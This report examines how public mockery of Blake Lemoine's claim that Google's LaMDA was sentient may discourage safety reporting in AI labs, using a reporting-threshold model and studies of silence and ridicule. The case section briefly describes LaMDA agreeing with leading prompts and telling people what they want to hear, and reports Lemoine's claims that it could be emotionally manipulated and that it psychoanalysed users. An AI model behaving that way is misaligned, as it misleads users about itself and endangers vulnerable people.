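# How Public Ridicule of One Employee's Claim Affects Safety Reporting Inside AI Labs

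## The Google engineer who said a chatbot was sentient

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, depend partly on their own employees to notice danger. An engineer testing a model may find a fault long before any regulator or outside researcher sees it. The finding helps only if the engineer tells someone, and engineers deciding whether to speak up have usually seen what happened to others who did. A safety concern is a belief that a model, product or decision could cause serious harm, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

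The best-known case of public ridicule of such a concern is Blake Lemoine's. In June 2022 Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, said publicly that a chatbot he had tested was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. Google had already rejected the claim. AI researchers rejected it too, some with arguments and some with jokes, and Google fired him in July. No known study measures how the episode affected other AI lab employees' willingness to report concerns, and the details of the case limit what anyone can infer from it.

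### What Lemoine tested and what he concluded

The chatbot was LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, described it as a family of neural networks, the largest with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Google had trained them on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text to predict what comes next. To answer a user, LaMDA generated several candidate replies, filtered them for safety, checked them against outside sources and ranked them. The ranking drew on the judgements of paid raters, who had marked sample replies as sensible, specific and interesting (roughly, likely to catch someone's attention). Google had tuned the system to produce replies that people find apt and engaging, which affects how much those replies can prove about sentience.

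Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation, and LaMDA was not his project. In 2021, a team checking whether LaMDA was safe enough for public products needed someone who knew about bias. Lemoine told Futurism in 2023 that evaluating LaMDA for bias was part of his job for one quarter. He changed one detail at a time and compared the results. In Mind Matters News' *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?* (2024), he gave the example of a story about a man applying for a bank loan. LaMDA would finish the story, and Lemoine would then run it again with a younger man, an older man, or a man of a different race.

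Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA about religion took him away from his assignment. According to *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), the Washington Post article that made the case public, LaMDA's replies turned to its own rights and personhood, and Lemoine pressed further. Lemoine, an ordained Christian mystic, told the Post that he had concluded, as a priest, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it. After his dismissal, he described the claim in TechTarget's *Ex-Google engineer Blake Lemoine discusses sentient AI* as a working hypothesis with inconclusive evidence, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that he had reached a conclusion before running experiments.

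Lemoine's main evidence was *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), a memo he shared with senior executives in April 2022. It reads as a single interview, but he explained in a note at the end that he and an unnamed collaborator had assembled it from nine conversations over two days in March. They had cut it for length, reordered some exchanges and reworded some of their own questions, which they marked as edited. He wrote that LaMDA's replies were verbatim, apart from some that they had joined together, and he linked the full logs so that colleagues could check. He was also more cautious than the later headlines, writing that nobody could yet say definitively whether LaMDA was sentient and asking Google to take the question seriously.

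The transcript was openly edited, but Lemoine's leading questions were a bigger weakness. Near the start, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient and asked whether this was true, and it agreed. Later he told it that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that it was a person. A system tuned to give apt and engaging replies can be expected to go along with such prompts whether or not it has any inner life, so its agreement is poor evidence either way. When the reporter, Tiku, asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it replied that it did not and that it was a dialogue agent. Lemoine said LaMDA had told her what she wanted to hear. That may well be right, but it applies just as well to the replies he had collected.

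Lemoine also raised safety concerns about LaMDA. He told TechTarget that emotional manipulation could get it to do things its developers had thought impossible. He told Futurism that he had warned Google about LaMDA's tendency to psychoanalyse its users, which he thought dangerous for people in distress. He also said that Google scrapped a release planned for autumn 2022 partly because of safety concerns he had raised. These accounts all come from him. If they are roughly true, he made one mistaken claim and gave at least one useful warning, and the public heard almost entirely about the mistaken claim.

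### Review, leave and dismissal

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of its Responsible Innovation group, looked into Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient and dismissed it. In a statement that appears in Metz's *No, Google's AI is not sentient*, Google said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns under its AI Principles and told him that the evidence did not support them. Google also said that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews under those principles, and that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with it without anyone else, as far as Google knew, making such wide-ranging claims.

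The hundreds of users who reported nothing may have had nothing to report, or some may have wondered whether LaMDA was sentient and kept it to themselves. The 11 reviews covered LaMDA as a system, and Google did not say what its reviewers had done to examine Lemoine's claim in particular. Lemoine told TechTarget that he had asked the head of Responsible Innovation what evidence would convince her, and that she had answered that nothing would, because programs cannot be sentient. This is his recollection alone, but it suggests why a reviewer might want to decide at the outset what evidence would count.

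The often-repeated account that people at Google questioned Lemoine's sanity comes from Lemoine himself, in a New York Times report that the Deccan Herald carried. "They have repeatedly questioned my sanity," he said, recalling that he was asked whether he had seen a psychiatrist recently. In context, "they" means the company, most directly its human resources department, and not the engineers he worked beside. According to the same report, the company had suggested he take mental health leave. A manager may suggest leave out of real concern, but the suggestion still shifts attention from the claim to the person who made it, and an employee who hears about it second-hand can't know the motive.

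By early June Lemoine had invited a lawyer to talk with LaMDA and had spoken to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. On Monday 6 June, Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. He told the New York Times that the day before, he had given a US senator's office documents that he said were evidence of religious discrimination by Google and its technology. Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to an internal mailing list of 200 people under the subject line "LaMDA is sentient" and asked them to look after LaMDA in his absence. According to Tiku, no one responded.

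Lemoine was already on leave when the Post published its story on 11 June. He put the edited interview online the same day. When Mind Matters News later asked why he had released an internal document, he said that creating intelligent entities was "no longer a private decision".

Google dismissed Lemoine on 22 July, and Kantrowitz (2022) reported it within hours in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient*. Hot Air's *Google fires engineer who called its AI sentient* (2022) has the fullest text of the company's statement. Google called the sentience claim "wholly unfounded", said it had spent many months clarifying this with Lemoine, and described those discussions as part of an "open culture". It said it dismissed him because he chose to "persistently violate clear employment and data security policies". Lemoine had given a different account from the first day of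 his leave. CNN (2022) quoted his post of 6 June, in which he tied the leave to "an investigation of AI ethics concerns I was raising within the company" and said Google might soon fire him. He also said that human resources had discriminated against his religious beliefs.

These explanations are compatible. Lemoine gave company material to outsiders, which most employers would discipline. But he did so after months of dispute over his concern, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against an employee it has come to see as troublesome. The public record does not show whether Google would have dismissed a better-liked engineer for the same disclosures.

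### Rejection and mockery

Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, found AI researchers almost unanimous that Lemoine was wrong. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models, pointed out that such systems predict patterns in text written by people, so a model trained on human dialogue would imitate it well. Lemoine believed that LaMDA was a different kind of system from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) describes an architecture similar to that of the GPT models, with a training set that leaned towards informal conversation. That training set partly explains why LaMDA sounded more like a person.

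Other critics explained why people might believe a chatbot is sentient. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led Google's Ethical AI team until the company forced them out in 2020 and 2021. In *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient*, Gebru and Mitchell (2022) recalled warning that fluent text leads people to perceive a mind where there is only pattern matching. Some people had already mistaken ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, for a person.

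None of these arguments shows that a machine could never be conscious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reasonably concludes that human-like dialogue alone does not justify attributing human-like experience to current models, but it leaves open whether a machine could be conscious. Some labs now research that question. Lemoine's evidence did not support his conclusion, and a reviewer could have told him so without ruling on whether machines can be conscious.

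The claim also drew jokes. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, compared it to a dog hearing a voice from a gramophone and thinking its master is inside. Marcus called it "nonsense on stilts" and used the same dog as an illustration. Guterl (2022) wrote in the Newsweek article *How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend, the Machine* that the story had met with "a dash of mockery" of the sort that people who report UFOs receive.

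Critics often combined argument and mockery in the same remark. Brynjolfsson's comparison makes a fair point, that a voice coming from a box does not prove someone is inside, but it also likens Lemoine to a dog. Ridicule means treating a claim, or the person who made it, as laughable, which is different from explaining why the claim is wrong. A colleague with a half-formed worry can learn from an explanation what a better case would need. Mockery mainly shows that colleague how they might be treated if they spoke up. Google's published statements contained no jokes. The ridicule on record came from researchers and journalists outside the company, over whom a lab has little control.

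Some critics objected less to the claim than to the attention it received. Gebru and Mitchell argued that talk of sentience distracts from harms already documented by researchers. They cited a study of GPT-3 in which 66 of 100 completions of a sentence about two Muslims walking into a place involved violence. They also wrote that such talk shifts responsibility from the company to its product. Meredith Whittaker, another former Google researcher, told Vice that the debate felt like "a well-calibrated distraction". Gebru was gentler about Lemoine himself. She told Metz that he was a victim of an industry that keeps hinting at conscious machines, and pointed to a tweet by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". Even when no one is afraid to report, a mistaken claim can crowd out valid ones by using up the time and patience of the people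 who would have listened to them.

### Error, ridicule and discipline

Lemoine made a claim that his evidence did not support, strangers mocked him for it, and Google disciplined him. Any of these can happen without the others. The public mockery cannot have caused his leave, which began five days before the Post's story. It could have contributed to his dismissal six weeks after the story, but no public evidence shows that it did.

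An engineer elsewhere in the company would have struggled to tell the order of events. Most people learned of the claim, the leave and the jokes over a single weekend. Only a small circle could read the personnel file, so everyone else had to guess why Lemoine was put on leave. SFist (2022), which mocked the claim, guessed that the reason was leaking and remarked that "people get canned for that". A reader who trusted Lemoine's account would have concluded that Google punishes employees for raising ethics concerns.

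The guess affects what the onlooker does next. Someone who blames the leak can keep using internal channels, and may even prefer them, while someone who blames the ethics concerns has reason to tell no one. Someone who blames the strangeness of the claim might still report an ordinary security flaw but hold back an observation that sounds odd. With a new technology, some valid warnings are likely to sound odd.

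Lemoine's case cannot isolate the effect of ridicule because it is only one of eight possible combinations of error, ridicule and discipline, each of which can be present or absent. A fair test would need comparisons, such as an employee who was wrong and ridiculed but followed the rules and kept the job. Even a count of concerns raised at Google before and after June 2022 would not have been enough, because staff already had other reasons to be careful. The departures of Gebru and Mitchell were recent, and in March 2022 Google had fired another AI researcher after a dispute over published work.

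Lemoine's story also helps define some terms. Speaking up means raising a concern, informally or through a formal channel, with someone who has the power to act on it, as Lemoine did with his April memo. Silence means having a concern but not raising it. Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger to an authority, to the public, or through a formal channel inside the organisation. Retaliation is adverse treatment of someone for raising a concern; Lemoine alleged it, and Google gave another reason for its treatment of him. A chilling effect is a fall in other people's willingness to speak up after they see what happened to one person.

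The case raises two questions for anyone who runs a lab's reporting channel: whether ridicule of one person, apart from any discipline, leads others to stay silent, and whether a channel can reject mistaken claims without having that effect.

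## How an employee decides whether to report, and what ridicule changes

An engineer who suspects that a model is dangerous is rarely certain, because a worrying test result may have an innocent explanation and one engineer usually sees only part of the system. Whether the engineer tells a manager depends partly on their reporting threshold, which is the lowest confidence at which they will report a concern. Seeing a colleague ridiculed for a mistake can raise that threshold, even if the engineer thinks the danger is just as likely as before.

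A simple model shows how this could happen. Its numbers are illustrative. As far as is known, nobody has measured them at an AI lab, so the model cannot predict how many reports a real lab would lose.

### The reporting threshold

Let p be the probability the employee assigns to the concern being right. An employee who reports always loses c, which covers the time reporting takes and the irritation it may cause. If the concern is right, the employee gains V, the value of a valid warning multiplied by the chance that someone acts on it. If the concern is wrong, the employee also loses R for having been wrong in front of other people. An employee who stays silent neither gains nor loses anything.

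The employee therefore gains V with probability p, loses R with probability 1 − p, and pays c in either case. Reporting is worthwhile when

pV − (1 − p)R − c > 0.

Multiplying out the bracket gives pV − R + pR − c > 0. Moving c and R to the right-hand side gives p(V + R) > c + R, and dividing both sides by V + R gives the threshold:

p > (c + R) / (V + R).

Suppose V is 100 and c is 5. If a mistaken report is only mildly embarrassing, R might also be 5, and the threshold is 10/105, or about 10%. An employee who thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious fault will report it. If R rises to 50 because people are still laughing about the last mistaken report, the threshold becomes 55/150, or about 37%, and the same employee will not report it.

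Staff who expect managers to ignore them have even less reason to report. If V halves to 50, the threshold is about 18% when R is 5 and 55% when R is 50.

*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) gives hospital whistleblowers almost the same payoffs, except that they are punished whenever managers decline a report, whether or not it was right. This may be closer to life at a lab, where colleagues can learn that reviewers rejected a claim long before anyone knows if it was true. Suppose reviewers accept only half of valid reports, and everyone whose report they reject incurs R. The employee's chance of acceptance is then p/2, so the original thresholds double, to about 19% and 73%. At the higher threshold, an employee with a 70% chance of being right would stay silent.

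Ercole's model also includes colleagues who could back up a report. Giving evidence may expose their own conduct, and they lose reputation if managers decline the report. Ridicule could therefore silence these witnesses as well as the person who first had the concern. In the model, protecting whistleblowers' jobs can bring in more reports without making managers more likely to accept them.

### Fewer reports and better statistics

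To see how a higher threshold affects a whole lab, suppose its staff have 200 concerns. Their confidence is well calibrated, so 20 of every 100 concerns held at 20% confidence are valid. V is still 100 and c is still 5.

| Confidence | Concerns | Valid concerns | Reports when R = 5 | Reports when R = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 60 | 12 | 60 | 0 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 40 | 40 |
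| Total | 200 | 41 | 100 (36 valid) | 40 (24 valid) |

When R rises from 5 to 50, reports fall from 100 to 40, and valid warnings fall from 36 to 24. The valid share rises from 36% to 60%, so a manager who judges the reporting channel by how often investigators confirm a report would think it had improved. The lab's statistics don't show the 12 lost warnings because nobody filed them.

Halving V changes none of these figures, because the new thresholds of 18% and 55% are still just below the confidence levels of 20% and 60%. If V falls slightly further, to 40, the thresholds become 22% and 61%, so the lab without ridicule loses all 60 reports from the middle group and the lab with ridicule receives no reports. Real confidence levels would be spread out, so reporting would fall more gradually, but ridicule is likely to do most harm where staff already doubt that anyone listens.

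The example also makes ridicule look better than it is, because it assumes that people know how likely they are to be right. An employee who is 90% sure but mistaken will report under either threshold, while a careful colleague who admits to doubt will not. Someone as convinced as Lemoine would easily clear a 37% threshold. Ridicule mostly discourages people who are unsure, and they may have better judgement than people who are certain.

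### Fear and futility

In the model, fear means a high c or R, and a sense of futility means a low V. Research on other workplaces suggests that both keep people silent. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 part-time MBA students who worked full-time in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. When explaining silence, 30% of the interviewees mentioned fear of a negative label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% fear of damaging a relationship, 25% futility, and 22.5% fear of retaliation or punishment. Most gave more than one reason.

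The interviewees worried less about the label than about what it would lead to. In Milliken and colleagues' account, they feared that coworkers would stop trusting a "troublemaker" and cooperate less, which would make the job harder to do well and eventually hurt the person's career. The sample was small and fairly young, and the study relied on memory, so the percentages are a poor guide to how common each fear is at an AI lab. They do show that many people fear social damage as well as dismissal.

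Most of this damage belongs in c, because an employee can be labeled a "troublemaker" even for a correct report. It therefore deters reporting more than ridicule of mistakes alone. If the extra penalty of 45 units fell on every report, the threshold would rise from 10% to 52%, compared with 37% if it fell only on mistaken ones. One man in the study described something close to ridicule. When he suggested new ideas at a meeting, senior managers "made me feel dumb for sharing my thoughts" and he received unkind emails. He then became cautious about speaking up. Other interviewees had learned caution from what happened to colleagues, an effect that experiments on observers can test more directly.

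Reducing fear may not be enough to bring in reports. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, combined earlier studies in a meta-analysis and then ran a six-month panel study. They found only a weak relationship between how much people spoke up and how much they held back (a correlation of −0.15), since the same person can raise some concerns and withhold others. Speaking up was more closely related to whether people thought it would make a difference, while silence was more closely related to psychological safety, the sense that one can take a risk in front of colleagues without suffering for it.

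According to Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary of the research, the meta-analysis covered 162 papers. Perceived impact accounted for 67% of the explained variation in speaking up, while psychological safety accounted for 85% of the explained variation in silence. If a lab stopped people from mocking mistaken reports, staff might therefore hold back less, but reporting might not increase much until they also believed that reports make a difference.

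Employees also stay quiet about everyday problems when they think speaking up is futile. Detert, Burris and Harrison wrote in Harvard Business Review in 2010 that more than 25% of employees withheld feedback on routine problems to avoid wasting their time. About 20% said fear of consequences had led them to withhold suggestions about ordinary problems.

The evidence from AI labs is mostly anecdotal. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, wrote in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* (2025) that AI employees suspected reporting would be ineffective or make their working lives harder. One insider told the initiative to expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". The initiative has also developed a survey with Coventry University on what stops staff at six leading AI companies from speaking up, and plans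 to publish a report.

Studies of the wider software industry suggest the same. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chipmaking and research. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said they worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally". In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software practitioners, 25% did not feel empowered to intervene when they noticed ethical problems in their employer's software, and 19% were unsure whether more senior colleagues would consider their concerns. Neither study separates ridicule from the other consequences of speaking up, so we can't use them to estimate R.

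### Beliefs that nobody tests

V, c and R are the employee's own estimates, and they can be badly wrong. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They interviewed employees at a large corporation, surveyed people elsewhere to check whether the beliefs were common, and then developed questionnaires to measure five of them. The beliefs were widespread and helped explain why employees stayed silent.

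Agility Visual lists five beliefs that employees may hold about speaking up. One is that whoever created a process will take offence at suggested changes. Another is that it is wrong to speak up without solid data or a solution. Employees may also believe that they should not raise a problem in front of their boss's superiors, or embarrass the boss by raising it in front of the group without warning. The fifth belief is that speaking up damages a career.

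People who hold such beliefs may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson, who write that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". Glassenberg's *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (2012) describes employees as having internalised these beliefs from dealing with authority over time. A new engineer may therefore have a high estimate of R before joining the lab.

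An employee who wrongly expects ridicule, and so never reports a doubtful concern, also never finds out that the reviewers would have been polite. Hearing about cases that went well might correct this belief, but those cases usually stay confidential, while a case like Lemoine's is widely known. Staff can end up estimating R from the worst example they have heard of. Most of the mockery of Lemoine came from outside Google, but that makes little difference if colleagues remember only that he spoke up and was ridiculed.

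### Which concerns disappear first

A higher threshold stops employees from reporting the concerns they are least sure of, and they are often least sure of a concern when it is new. An engineer who has seen a model behave strangely twice might be 20% sure that something is wrong, and 40% sure after another month of tests. The engineer would report at once with a threshold of 10%, but a month later with a threshold of 37%, perhaps after the model's release. Engineers would never report some early concerns, because they have other work or no access to the data that would settle the question.

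Queen's University's *Why employees hesitate to speak up at work*, which draws on five studies with nearly 1,500 participants, recommends that employees gather evidence and consider whether their idea is practical before speaking up. That advice suits a proposal to change a process, but an employee with a safety concern may need to report it to get the evidence, because someone else controls the logs or has the authority to order more tests. Employees who believe they need solid data before speaking up would keep such concerns from the people who could check them.

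Unusual concerns are vulnerable because they are easier to laugh at, which makes R higher, though they may be no less likely to be true. High stakes offset this only in part. If a warning could prevent a disaster, V might be 1,000, and with R at 50 the threshold would be only about 5%. But claims about disasters can also sound absurd, and if R also rises tenfold, to 500, the threshold is back at about 34%.

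Junior staff probably need more confidence than senior staff before they report. They can expect less attention, which lowers V, and they have not built a reputation that would survive a mistake, which raises R. In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 32.5% of participants mentioned personal characteristics such as inexperience or low rank as a reason for silence. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies, including a laboratory experiment and a survey of healthcare workers, in which a sense of powerlessness played a key role.

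Some evidence counts against a simple link between status and silence. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* (Some Selected Stories) reports that Detert and colleagues found no differences in withholding by gender, education or income among 439 full-time employees. None of these is the same as rank or time in the job, but a lab should not assume that its well-paid senior researchers speak freely.

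### When deterrence saves reviewers' time

There is a case for some deterrence, because every report takes a reviewer's time and some are too weak to be worth that time. If no one ever hesitated, the lab in the example would also receive the 100 concerns held at 5% confidence, of which 95 are mistaken.

Raising R from 5 to 50 deterred 60 reports, 12 of them valid, so reviewers would have done five reviews for each valid warning they found. Deterring those reports is worthwhile only if missing a valid warning does less harm than doing five reviews. That may be true of complaints about minor bugs, but it is hard to believe of concerns about serious harm.

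The argument for deterrence is stronger when reviewers cannot investigate every report, but even then deterrence helps only if they are also bad at sorting reports. Suppose they have time for 40 investigations. When R is 5, 100 reports arrive, and reviewers who pick 40 at random can expect to find about 14 valid warnings. When R is 50, only the 40 strongest reports arrive, and 24 of them are valid. Reviewers picking at random from the 100 reports would need to investigate 67 to do as well. If they can tell which reports have better support, however, they can investigate the strongest 40 first, find the same 24 valid warnings, and still have the other 60 reports on file.

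Reporting offices do get overloaded. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year. Critics say that its team of 30 to 50 people is far too small. A single lab is unlikely to receive nearly that many reports, and it can hire more reviewers if it does.

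Weak reports can also make investigators less willing to look into reports. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested this in a laboratory experiment on corporate misconduct. Protecting whistleblowers led to more reports, but claims without merit reduced prosecutors' incentive to investigate. An earlier version of the paper, *Whistle-Blower Protection*, compared two legal standards. Protection based only on the whistleblower's belief increased both truthful and fraudulent reports, and a stricter standard based on facts eased the problem.

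Those false claims were fraudulent, unlike an honest mistake about a model, but the experiment still gives labs a reason to ask for some evidence. Asking for it raises c slightly for everyone and doesn't change R. If describing the evidence doubled c from 5 to 10, with R at 5, the threshold would rise only to about 14%, so employees who are 20% confident would still report. The evidence would also give reviewers better information, which ridicule does not.

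### Conscience, loyalty and anger

The model assigns no penalty to silence, but people who suspect serious harm may find it hard to live with having said nothing. Suppose an employee who stays silent about a valid concern feels guilt of size G. The threshold becomes (c + R) / (V + G + R). If V is 100, c is 5 and R is 50, adding guilt of 100 lowers the threshold from 37% to 22%. The employees with 20% confidence would still say nothing unless G exceeded 125.

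People who report often act on conscience. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries and found apparent moral motives in at least 87% of cases and an apparent grudge in at least 33%. An angry employee may disregard a risk that would stop a calmer colleague, but the anger does not make the concern wrong.

Loyalty may lead an employee to report a problem to protect the company from a disaster, or to stay silent to protect a colleague from blame. A fifth of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had worried about upsetting, embarrassing or harming someone else. Such worries raise c even in a lab where nobody mocks mistakes.

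Employees also weigh the decision less calmly than the model implies. Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people more easily recall things that confirm their fear, and so may overestimate the danger of speaking up. One vivid memory of a colleague's humiliation could outweigh several reports that went smoothly.

The whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample faced many of the same deterrents as people who stay silent. Fear of retaliation was present in 43–83% of cases, doubt that anyone would act in 40–83%, and social costs in 47–77%. The ranges are wide because information was often missing. All 30 eventually spoke up, and their cases became famous, so the sample cannot show how often people who feel morally obliged to speak up stay silent. One man in financial services told Milliken and colleagues that he thought his firm was treating a co-worker unfairly and felt "a moral imperative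 to act, but in the end, I did nothing".

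## What studies show about people who watch someone else being ridiculed or punished

Ridicule of one employee can silence others only if they come to expect similar treatment. In experiments, people who had just watched someone mock another person went along with others more and avoided a realistic challenge, which supports part of this explanation. It is less clear whether they also keep quiet about danger, because hospital simulations have given conflicting results. The best causal evidence on reporting is about the fear of losing a job, and ridicule may work quite differently.

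### Experiments on watching ridicule

Janes and Olson, in *Is It You or Is It Me?* (2010), described three experiments on ridicule, two of which they first published in 2000. They coined the term "jeer pressure" for the effect of ridicule on people who watch it.

In the first experiment, participants watched one of three eight-minute videos of a stand-up comedian. One group heard him ridicule another man, another heard him tell the same jokes about himself, and a control group heard jokes with no target. Participants then rated how funny four cartoon strips were, on a sheet that already showed ratings supposedly from previous participants. The researchers had invented those ratings and given the funniest cartoons the lowest scores. People who had heard the comedian ridicule someone else gave ratings closer to the false ones than the other two groups did.

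Participants also threw rope rings at a peg from any distance they liked. Earlier research had found that people who fear failure tend to stand either very close, where they can hardly miss, or so far away that they have an excuse for missing. Participants who had watched another man being ridiculed chose these extremes more often, while the other groups chose moderate distances.

The second experiment separated the effect of seeing ridicule from the effect of seeing mistakes, which is not possible in Lemoine's case. An instructor in a video about changing a bicycle tyre made several mistakes. He made fun of himself in one version, his assistant made the same remarks about him in another, and a control version contained no such remarks. Viewers who heard the assistant ridicule the instructor conformed more and showed more fear of failure, as in the first experiment. Viewers who heard the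 instructor mock himself behaved like the control group, so seeing someone make mistakes was not enough to make people cautious.

Janes and Olson also tested a possible explanation by having participants decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Those who had watched the assistant's ridicule were faster than the others at recognising words such as "humiliated" and "mocked", relative to neutral words, which suggests that rejection was on their minds. This difference statistically accounted for their greater fear of failure but not for their conformity, which may have come from a wish not to stand out. If so, reassuring staff that nobody will reject them might calm them without making them more willing to disagree.

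The viewers were watching recordings of strangers, so they were in no danger of ridicule themselves. Janes and Olson expect stronger effects in real life, where onlookers could be ridiculed next. That is plausible, but people at work also know the target and may decide that the target deserved the ridicule or that they would never make the same mistake.

The researchers expected watching ridicule to make people less creative, but it did not do so in any of the three experiments. In the third, a professor teaching haiku told gentler jokes, and viewers who saw him tease himself scored higher on a creativity test than the other two groups. Managers who joke about their own mistakes might therefore put staff at ease, although self-mockery did not increase viewers' creativity in the first two experiments.

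The evidence has other limits. Agreeing with a stranger's opinion of a cartoon requires no sacrifice, and the 2010 account gives the direction of the differences but not their size. Both conformity results also come from the same two researchers, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Ridicule can also teach people to avoid one particular behaviour. Janes and Olson describe a 1981 experiment in which university students received one of three course handouts. Students whose handout had cartoons mocking people who skipped the reading did better on a surprise quiz than students who received plain insults or a gentle reminder. The students knew exactly which behaviour the cartoons mocked, while Lemoine's colleagues had to work out which behaviour had drawn the ridicule. The mockery may have usefully taught engineers not to ask a chatbot leading questions and then believe the answers,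 but some colleagues could have concluded that his mistake was to speak up at all.

Onlookers may also overestimate how many people agree with the mockery. Willer (2009) demonstrated "false enforcement" in the laboratory, where people press others to follow a norm that they themselves privately doubt. An engineer who thinks machine consciousness is an open question might joke about Lemoine to avoid looking gullible, and listeners would then wrongly count that engineer among the people who find the question absurd.

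The target's own reaction may also matter. In *Shame Broadcasts Social Norms*, Schaumberg and Skowronek (2024) varied whether a person expressed shame about a behaviour, and measured what onlookers inferred about the norm and how they intended to behave. They concluded that people learn what the norm is from another person's shame. Lemoine kept defending his claim in interviews, so a colleague who was visibly ashamed of a mistaken report might discourage others more than he did, even if far fewer people had heard about it.

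### Rudeness and speaking up in hospitals

Medical simulations come closer to safety reporting, because researchers can stage an emergency and see who speaks up. They usually study rudeness, which is milder and less specific than ridicule. *Predictors and triggers of incivility within healthcare teams*, a 2020 review, cites a simulation in which rudeness made medical students speak up less. But *Exposure to incivility does not hinder speaking up* (Vauk, Seelandt and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised simulation trial that found no such effect.

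Friedman and colleagues also found no effect when they varied how a senior anaesthetist treated trainees. According to *Power and conflict* (2015), a summary on the US patient-safety website PSNet, the senior doctor made wrong decisions during a simulated airway emergency while following either a hierarchical or an inclusive script. Trainees were about as likely to speak up under both.

Simulations tend to be small, so they may find no effect even when there is a moderate one. The emergencies they simulate are also unlike most concerns at an AI lab. When a patient cannot breathe and a senior doctor is making a clear mistake, a trainee has good evidence, a great deal at stake and only minutes to act. In the threshold model both p and V are high, so a somewhat larger social penalty would change few decisions. An engineer with a 20% suspicion and no deadline can hesitate much more easily.

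*The flip side of speaking up* (2020), a qualitative study of operating theatre teams, concluded that the response to a concern affects the person who raised it, the staff who are watching and the patient's care. It found that the response could bring a team together or cause distress and tension.

*The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (Riskin, Erez and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial in which participants were the targets of rudeness, not observers. Seventy-two staff from neonatal intensive care units in four Israeli hospitals worked in 24 teams, each with one doctor and two nurses. The teams treated a mannequin representing a premature baby with a rapidly worsening bowel disease. They believed that a visiting American expert was watching by webcam, but his comments were pre-recorded. Teams in the rudeness group heard him say that he was "not impressed with the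 quality of medicine in Israel", and later that staff like those he had seen there would not last a week in his department. The control teams heard neutral comments.

Three judges, who did not know which teams had heard the insults, scored each participant from 1 to 5. Members of the insulted teams averaged 2.65 for diagnosis, against 3.18 in the control teams, and 2.77 against 3.26 for carrying out procedures. The widest gap was in recognising cardiac tamponade, a dangerous build-up of fluid around the heart, where the insulted teams averaged 2.15 and the control teams 3.18.

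The judges also rated whether participants shared vital information in time. The insulted teams did this less well, and the difference statistically explained part of their poorer diagnosis. Some participants may have held back concerns, but rudeness also interferes with working memory, so some may have noticed less and had less to share. The trial's results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

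In the study by Riskin and colleagues, rudeness alone explained 10% of the variance in diagnostic performance and about 11% in procedural performance. In their discussion section, they attribute 52% of the variance in diagnostic performance to rudeness, but that figure comes from a model that also included information-sharing and help-seeking. The same judges scored both teamwork and performance, so their general impression of a participant could have influenced all the scores and inflated the 52% figure.

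Later trials give some support to the finding on performance. In *Rudeness and Medical Team Performance* (2017), 39 neonatal teams attended a workshop where some heard rude remarks from an actor playing the patient's mother. A summary by the National Academy of Medicine reports that rudeness again harmed diagnosis, treatment and teamwork. *Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing*, a 2025 review, describes a less consistent result from a trial with 58 nurses. In a simulated resuscitation, teams that had met a rude actor scored about as well overall as the control teams, but 66% of them gave two shocks, a serious error that no control team made.

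There is also some evidence that rudeness affects performance in people who only witness it. Riskin and colleagues cite a 2009 experimental paper by Porath and Erez, *Overlooked but Not Untouched*, which reported that rudeness reduces onlookers' performance on routine and creative tasks. The result for creative tasks seems inconsistent with that of Janes and Olson, who did not find any loss of creativity.

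The rudeness came from outside the team in both of Riskin's trials and from strangers in Janes and Olson's videos. A lab therefore can't assume that mockery by outsiders, which is mostly what Lemoine faced, has no effect on its staff.

### Scientists whose grants politicians attacked

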